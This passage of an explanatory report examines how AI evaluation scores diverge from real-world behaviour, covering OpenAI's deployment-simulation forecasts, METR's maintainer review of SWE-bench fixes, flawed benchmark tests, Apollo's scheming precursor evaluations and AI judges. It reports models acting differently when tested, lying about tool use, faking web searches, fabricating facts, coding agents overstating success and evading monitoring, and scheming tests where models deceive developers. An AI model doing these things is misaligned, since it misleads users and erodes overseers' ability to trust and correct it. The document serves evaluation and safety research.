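
A's lead in pass rate = A's lead in the target + (A's gap − B's gap)

If the two gaps are equal, they cancel and the comparison is exactly right, however large the gaps are. The ImageNet ranking held for a similar reason, because accuracy on the new images fell by about the same amount for every model. The order is wrong only when the gaps differ by more than the true lead.

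### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 50% of hard ones, while model B succeeds on 70% of routine tasks and 80% of hard ones. The grader is perfect, both models behave the same way in tests and in use, and all failures are equally bad, so only the task mix can cause a gap. In the last row of the table, a failure on a hard task is instead ten times as bad as one on a routine task.

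| Measure | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a test with 50% routine tasks | 70% | 75% | B |
| Success in use with 90% routine tasks | 86% | 71% | A |
| The same use, weighted by cost | 69% | 75% | B |

A buyer who relied on the test would choose B, although A's true success rate is 15 points higher. The test understates A's rate by 16 points and overstates B's by 4, so it puts A 5 points behind. The two models succeed equally often when 60% of tasks are routine, and A leads when the share is higher.

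No change in the mix could reverse the ranking if one model were better at both types of task. The BenchPress results suggest that this is common when one model is much more capable overall. Reversals are more likely between models of similar overall strength that are good at different things, and buyers often have to choose between such models.

If the evaluator knows the mix of tasks in real use, reweighting the items corrects the error from the task mix. Each routine item gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each hard item 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. On a test with 250 items of each type, A passes 225 routine items and 125 hard ones, for a weighted total of 225 × 1.8 + 125 × 0.2 = 430 out of 500, or 86%. The same calculation gives 71% for B. Importance sampling uses the same correction, which works only if the test includes every type of task that occurs in use.

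Those weights don't change the other three parts. In the last row of the table, B has the lower expected cost of failure even though A succeeds more often. B is better whenever a hard failure is more than six times as bad as a routine one. An evaluator who knew how bad each kind of failure would be could include that in the weights, but records of how people use the model don't contain this information, so someone has to judge it.

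Weights can't correct a biased grader, because they change how much each verdict counts, not whether it is correct. AI judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, according to El Filali and Bedar. If the judge passed half of B's wrong answers and none of A's, B's reweighted score would be 85.5%, almost level with A's 86%. B would still succeed only 71% of the time in use.

Reweighting also can't correct for behaviour that changes under test. Suppose A works more carefully in tests than with customers, where it succeeds on only 70% of routine tasks. Its success rate in use is then 68%, below B's 71%, but its reweighted score is still 86%. Reweighting can't reveal this difference because every test item records A's more careful behaviour.

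## The case for scoring AI evaluations against what happens after release

No one would see that model A behaves differently with customers than in tests unless they compared the test results with records from real use. With enough of these comparisons, a developer could score the test itself by how well it predicts behavior in real use.

### Grading predictions

In 2024 Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposed a way to check how well people understand their own evaluations. Users put a released model in far more situations than evaluators can try, so it matters how well a developer can generalise from the situations it has tested. In a "prediction evaluation", the developer sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of another. Chan's main example is a regulator that has to approve high-risk models before release:

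1. The developer submits a model and its own test results.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail.
3. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each new test, in a monitored setting where it can't run them.
4. The regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

A developer who is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions does no better than guessing. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. Chan suggests, as a possible standard, requiring the developer to beat a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

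Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it. But if the regulator punished only underestimates, developers would learn to overestimate everything, so Chan suggests also grading their reasoning or penalising consistent overestimation.

In this scheme the target quantity is still a test result. Chan argued that a developer who can't predict new tests probably can't predict real use either. But predicting new tests well wouldn't show that a developer can predict real use, and the same was true of BenchPress. Chan also doubted whether the exercise would be worthwhile, since an unsure developer could run more tests, and people might all be equally bad at predicting.

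### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since published forecasts that it could check against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an existing model and replay them with its unreleased successor. They call this deployment simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
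2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another AI model apply it to the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model. The share flagged is the production rate.

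This design shrinks two of the four parts of the gap between a pass rate and its target. Because the conversations are a random sample of recent use, the task mix is wrong only as far as use changes between releases. Real conversations also contain few signs of a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests, such as coding problems and mathematics exams, as evaluations.

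That comparison measures whether a model can recognise a test, not whether its behaviour changes as a result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in agent safety tests and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests, so a safety test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect to a correct one.

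Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Their target quantity is therefore the rate of misbehaviour in one part of real use.

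For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. The production rates came from about 700,000 conversations held between one and three weeks after release.

### Two simpler forecasts

A forecast is worth making only if it is more accurate than what the developer could have predicted without it, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two baselines.

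The first is Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses in its launch decisions. It consists of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, but only 0.063% of its replies in production contained harassment. To turn the test results into forecasts, Williams and colleagues plotted each category's test failure rate against its production rate for the three earlier models, using logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. They could do this for nine categories of forbidden content, but each fit is fragile because it rests on only three points.

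The other baseline forecasts no change, so its prediction for GPT-5.4 is GPT-5.2's production rate. It takes almost no effort and covers all 20 categories.

### Predicting the direction of change

Someone deciding on a release may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues examined three successive upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers. In 13 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

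Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any of its prompts. Williams and colleagues counted a tie as a wrong answer, which is reasonable because a tie gives the developer no prediction. But these ties show that the test was too easy in one category, which is weak evidence about selected prompts in general. Without the extremism cases, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10.

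In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance. Mistakes about small changes matter less, but a developer can't tell beforehand which changes will be small.

### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, where the error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. If the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5.

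The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and a forecaster can score well just by knowing which ones are common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

Simulation did better than the other method in some categories and worse in others. The table shows three of each, with rates per 100,000 replies.

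| Misbehaviour | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Error of simulation | Error of repeating the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
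| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

For lying about tools, simulation correctly forecast that the rate would triple, which no one could have learned from GPT-5.2's record.

### The registered tests

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before GPT-5.4 came out, so that they couldn't choose a favourable test after seeing the results. Two of the hypotheses were that simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates and better than Challenging Prompts. To test these, they scored each forecast by its binomial negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the forecast assigned a higher probability to the observed count.

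They then compared the average scores with a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, the difference between their scores in any category is as likely to favour one as the other. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of these that favour simulation at least as strongly as the real data do.

Simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which gives no support to the claim that simulation is better. A few categories largely decided this result. Simulation lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and gained most on lying about tools. If its forecast for fabricated facts had matched the previous rate, the average would have favoured simulation.

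Simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 (24 of the 512 combinations). One of the largest differences was in help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt in that category, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 13.2.

Williams and colleagues changed the forecasts or the data twice after registering the study, so they say readers should not treat the p-value of 0.047 as confirmatory, even though it would normally count as significant.

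| Stage | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with a more realistic simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with two errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made the April forecasts after the release but didn't look at the production rates until the following day, so the forecasts were blind to the outcome. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look better than it was, and the team corrected them and reported the effect. The forecasts they made before release did not significantly support either claim.

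### Knowing when to trust a forecast

Williams and colleagues say simulation did poorly against previous rates because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and because the simulation has a fixed bias that does the most harm when rates change little. Simulation had the smaller multiplicative error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

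This split makes simulation look good partly by construction. Repeating the old rate forecasts no change, so its error equals the size of the change. Sorting the categories by how much they changed therefore puts that method's largest errors in one group and its smallest in the other. A developer can't sort the categories this way before release.

The developer can see where the forecast differs from the current rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the rate rose when it had been forecast to fall.

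Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, instead of the old model's production rate, removes some of this error. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were far too low, but they were close to each other, which at least suggests that not much would change. Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates with each other when they predicted directions, which may be one reason those predictions did better.

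### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own conversations. This allows them to split any error into two factors:

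actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate in own conversations) × (rate in own conversations / forecast)

The first factor compares real and simulated replies by the same model to the same kind of conversation. Any difference must come from the environment, such as software settings or a search tool that behaves differently in the simulation. The second factor compares two simulations that differ only in whose conversations they use, so it measures the effect of a change in the conversation mix. A forecast can be right by luck if the two effects cancel, as when the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

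Most of the largest errors came from the environment. The conversation mix never caused more than about a 2.5-fold error, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

That is better than if users had changed their habits unpredictably, because engineers can improve a simulation. But the developer can calculate the split only after release, when it has conversations with the new model. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a forecast jump in misbehaviour is real. Until someone scores the improved version's forecasts against production rates, it's hard to say how much more to trust them.

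The conversation mix may become a bigger problem in future. The typical category varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions over that time. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better. They also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model that can do something quite new, since users would start asking for things that no old conversation contains.

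### Agents that use tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may read files, run code and send requests hundreds of times in one session. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the results of the tool calls.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A separate model compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to the network. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

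When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The model and the sessions were the same, so this tests only the environment. It doesn't show how accurate a forecast for a new agent would be.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast covers only the misbehaviours on the list, so the method also includes a search for others. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have uncovered calculator hacking before that model's release, but they ran the search afterwards, when they already knew the behaviour existed. Calculator hacking is the only new type of misbehaviour they know of in these releases, so the evidence is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

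The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new misbehaviours. If the search catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, that result rules out new misbehaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods.

### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with each model's production rates.

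The mean error with WildChat data was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× with recent private conversations, a modest loss for data two to three years old. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For dishonest behaviour, OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without that reasoning, the mean error on those categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant.

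Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a larger version of the test. It covers five models and 19 categories, so the figures differ. Predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. They also ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by production rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The method therefore picks up real differences between models as well as differences in how common each misbehaviour is.

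The method did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. Raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large in these categories as in the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so a model has little chance to misreport a long piece of work. This is a serious weakness because the four most common misbehaviours in GPT-5.4's production data are all in this group.

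Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. But Sheahan and Carroll had no production rates for the other companies' models, so the result is evidence only of convergent validity, meaning that the two tests agree. They add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

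### The same graders on both sides

Deployment simulation uses the same graders for the forecast and the outcome. This is necessary for a fair comparison, but it means the score can't be used to detect the graders' mistakes.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 good replies. If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000, the grader will report about 28, of which 8 are real failures and 20 are false alarms. A perfect simulation would also forecast 28, so the score would show no error even though the true rate is 10. The false alarms also hide errors in the forecast. If the true rate doubled to 20 but the forecast stayed at 28, the measured rate would rise only to 36, and the forecast would seem to be off by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.

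Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already checked for its published safety reports, and they accept that the graders may be imperfect. They worry more about later models. Several categories depend on a model's written reasoning to show that it knows it is being dishonest. If later models stop showing this, the forecast and the measured production rate will both fall, and the forecast will still look accurate. To catch this, someone would have to check a sample of replies another way, such as by testing whether the model's factual claims are true.

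### Models that never come out

Only a released model has a production rate. If a forecast is so alarming that the developer cancels the release or retrains the model, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. OpenAI has already used results from the simulation in decisions about releases and safeguards. Forecasts with known outcomes will therefore come mostly from models that looked safe enough to release, a bias similar to the one in posteriordb's reference answers.

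Because of this bias, a method with a good record on well-behaved models could still raise false alarms about others, or miss problems that only a much more capable model would have. The 60 forecasts published so far also come from one company and cover one series of similar models. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to other safety checks, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

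### Who can check

OpenAI supplied the production rates, the forecasts and the graders behind these results. Registering the forecasts publicly made them harder to change quietly, but outsiders can't check the failure counts.

Outside researchers are beginning to get some access. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described an agreement under which staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal alignment tests. They will see models' private reasoning and records of past tests. OpenAI will decide on any requests for further access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The announcement doesn't mention access to the ChatGPT conversations needed to recalculate a production rate.

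Outsiders can also collect their own records of real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. Agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. These sessions may not be typical of how most people use coding agents, but they contain the long tasks and tool calls that WildChat lacks. Researchers could replay them with a new agent to forecast its failures, then check the forecast against sessions they collect after that agent's release.

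## How closely test results have tracked the outcomes they stand for

Few developers publish production rates, so researchers usually check a test against something closer to the outcome, such as an expert's judgment of the same work. These comparisons show how far a pass rate can be from its target and whether the gap is similar for every model. If the gap is similar, a buyer can still use the pass rate to choose between models, even though the rate itself is wrong.

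### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software projects, maintainers review each proposed change and either merge it or ask for improvements. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, replaces their judgment with automated tests. An AI agent reads a description of a real problem and writes a fix. A program then checks that fix with tests based on the original human fix, which the agent never sees.

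In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept fixes that pass the tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

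METR treated the 68% as a measure of how inconsistent reviewers are and divided every acceptance rate by it. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below it before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

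Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke existing code or failed to fix the problem. A user who only needs working software may not care about style, so the size of the gap depends partly on the target. But METR found a similar gap when it counted any change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The adjustment itself assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and a share b of bad ones. If a share q of a model's changes are good, then

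acceptance rate = 0.68q + b(1 − q)

With an acceptance rate of 34%, q is 50% if b is zero but only about 41% if b is 10%, so METR's adjusted scores may be too high. METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

The agents were also at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. It also warns that the study covers 95 tasks from one benchmark and that reviewing old problems without the usual automated checks isn't fully realistic.

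Agents have improved since then, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current ones. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does not repeat the maintainer study. The closest newer work is *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark that turns maintainers' past review comments into additional tests. It found that many fixes still pass the functional tests while violating requirements a maintainer would enforce.

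A merge is also only a proxy for working software, so finding out whether a change made software faster requires measuring its speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen met the study's standard for an improvement, but nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

### Tests that reject good code

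Tests can also fail code that works. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found wrongly rejected work on one task. With a sample this small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports far more errors of this kind. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description, so an agent could fix the problem correctly and still fail.

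The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample can show how tests go wrong, but not how often they do across the whole benchmark. If the flaws were confined to the 138 tasks, they would affect about 16% of the 500.

Adding tests can catch more incorrect changes, but it can also cause correct ones to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had previously passed. Before that comparison, the project's developers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests, which might otherwise have rejected good alternatives.

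Flawed tests can also favour some models over others. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or human fixes, presumably from its training data. A model trained on the original fix may use the function name that the tests require, while an equally capable model not trained on the fix would fail. The difference in their pass rates would then reflect training data rather than programming ability.

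OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

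### Early-warning tests for scheming

Some of the most serious AI risks have no real examples to review yet, so developers test for abilities they expect to appear first. These "precursor" evaluations are meant to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether its own precursor evaluations gave such a warning.

The danger was scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know, two abilities it thought scheming would require. In December 2024, it released tests of scheming itself. Apollo gave a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else, and recorded whether it deceived or undermined them.

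Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation. Every task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how much help the model got. In one precursor task, the model has to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks. The easy version explains the filter and gives the location of the list of blocked words. The hard version gives no hint, so the model has to notice that something has changed its output.

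Apollo Research first looked for an alarm threshold, a precursor score that every model reaches before its scheming score becomes worrying. Of the 100 threshold combinations tried at each difficulty level, some produced few missed warnings, but often only because the condition was almost trivially true, for example when only scheming scores above 0.85 counted as worrying. The researchers also checked whether models scored higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests, as they should if the precursor abilities come first. This mostly held for the easy and medium versions but not for the hard ones.

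The researchers tried to predict scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line, but the fit was poor. They rated the precursor tests' predictive power as low to medium, which they consider clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions. The easy versions of the tests were somewhat useful, and the hard versions were neutral or misleading. A developer in 2024 would have made worse predictions, because the researchers already knew the scheming results when they looked for a relationship.

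The hard precursors seem to have failed because each depended on one unexpected insight. Even capable models often missed it and scored zero, so their scores didn't distinguish them. The scheming tests may also be part of the problem, because they measure a model's willingness to scheme as well as its ability. General capability scores correlated at 0.82 with the precursor results but only 0.41 with the scheming results. Squaring these figures suggests that general capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the precursor results and a sixth of the variation in the scheming results.

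The study's target was itself a set of tests in invented situations, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown how often released models scheme. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible, which removes one proxy, but the test still differs from real use.

### Errors that cancel

An evaluation can get many individual cases wrong and still report almost the right pass rate. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) shows how easily this happens, using a wargame with an AI referee. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success. The referee converts that chance into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds.

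Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the dice rolls fixed and changed only the referee. Under the published rules, 271 actions succeeded. When a panel of four AI judges set the targets, 40 outcomes changed, but the number of successes rose by only 8. This means that 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. In general,

outcomes changed = gains + losses

change in pass count = gains − losses

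The pass count therefore shows only the difference between the two kinds of change. The table gives some of Epstein's results, along with the gains and losses calculated from these equations.

| Referee | Outcomes changed | Gains | Losses | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | – | – | – | 271 |
| Panel of four AI judges | 40 | 24 | 16 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 5, judging freely | 47 | 28 | 19 | 280 |
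| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely | 44 | 12 | 32 | 251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook's target | 18 | 13 | 5 | 279 |

The panel and the last referee produced the same total, although the panel changed more than twice as many outcomes.

Much of the disagreement was random. Rerunning a judge on the same actions changed 14% to 16% of outcomes when it set targets freely, and 3% to 6% when it started from the rulebook's number. Replacing Opus with Gemini when the judges set targets freely changed 17.5% of outcomes, only about three points more than expected from repeat runs of the same judges.

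Letting errors cancel out is harmless if the user only wants the total and all the errors are random. It is less reliable when a conclusion depends on a small part of the data. One published finding from the game depended on only 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein measured how much rulings vary, not which are right, and has not yet tested whether AI judges behave the same way when they grade the work of other AI systems.

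### Four evaluators of the same runs

To find out which verdicts are wrong, someone has to establish the right answers independently. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, did this for customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail settings. Two models, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, produced 2,160 runs in which they talked to simulated customers and could change a database. Im scored every run in four ways:

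- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with a prepared correct answer.
- An AI judge read the record of the conversation and the agent's actions.
- The same AI judge read this record together with the company's policy.
- A simple program checked only whether the agent should have changed the database and whether it did.

The first AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. A developer with no correct answers to check the verdicts against could have mistaken that consistency for accuracy. Companies running such agents often don't have correct answers, which is why they use AI judges.

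Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The table compares the evaluators' verdicts with these labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly. It includes a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, that Im tested on the labelled runs. Weighting the labels to represent all 2,160 runs gives a true success rate of about 56.8%. The last column is calculated from that figure and the error rates.

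| Evaluator | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Resulting pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% | 52.6% |
| Simple program | 21.6% | 1.9% | 76.5% |
| AI judge | 39.9% | 1.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 13.1% | 13.2% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts give an almost exactly correct pass rate, but they are wrong for more than a quarter of the runs. The benchmark's scoring makes fewer mistakes on individual runs, but its pass rate is off by about four percentage points. On these data, GPT-5.6 Sol is better for a user who wants only the pass rate, and the benchmark's scoring is better for a developer who wants to find and fix failed runs.

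Errors on the worst failures did not usefully cancel out. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that policy prohibited, such as cancelling a reservation. The original AI judge passed all 11, possibly because the conversations ended politely. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. With the policy in its instructions, it correctly failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right.

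The human labels also have limits. Both annotators work for the same organisation, and they agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of runs even after discussing the criteria. No evaluator judged compliance more accurately than a rule that always answers "compliant". Im therefore doesn't rank the evaluators on compliance.

### When a gap leaves the ranking intact

If test results differ from real outcomes by the same amount for every model, the difference cancels out when models are compared. The difference is rarely the same for every model, but some kinds of variation can leave the ranking unchanged.

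Suppose a grader passes a share α of wrong answers and fails a share β of right ones, and these shares are the same for every model. For a model with true success rate s,

pass rate = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α = α + s(1 − α − β)

The gap between the expected pass rate and the success rate s is α − s(α + β), so it is different for strong and weak models. But as long as α + β is less than 1, the expected pass rate still ranks models correctly. The grader's errors only shrink the differences between models, multiplying them by 1 − α − β.

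Shrinking the gap between models can still make a test useless. For the first AI judge in Im's study, α is about 0.92 and β about 0.03, so the factor is about 0.04. If the same error rates applied to two models whose true success rates were 20 points apart, their pass rates would differ by less than one point. With 500 questions, a pass rate of 95% has a standard error of about one point, so chance could easily hide that difference. Under the benchmark's own scoring, the 20-point gap would shrink only to about 13 points.

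METR's results might partly fit this pattern. If maintainers accept half of the passing changes whichever model wrote them, models with pass rates of 40% and 80% have acceptance rates of 20% and 40%. The gap between pass rate and acceptance rate doubles from 20 to 40 points, but the models' ranking stays the same. A constant proportion would also make acceptance rise more slowly than pass rates over time, and METR found that it did, by 9.6 points a year. The evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release.

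The ranking becomes unreliable when a grader makes different errors on different models. METR's maintainers found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code, so tests that ignore quality would bias the comparison towards GPT-5. Memorised solutions and judges that prefer their own model family also bias comparisons. Applying the same correction to every score cannot remove these biases.

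Even a correct ranking doesn't show how large an improvement is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a higher score is reasonable evidence that a model is better, but that a small increase in score may represent a large gain in capability, or the reverse. So even if every SWE-Bench Pro task were sound, the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% wouldn't show that agents became three or four times as capable.

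### How widespread the problem is

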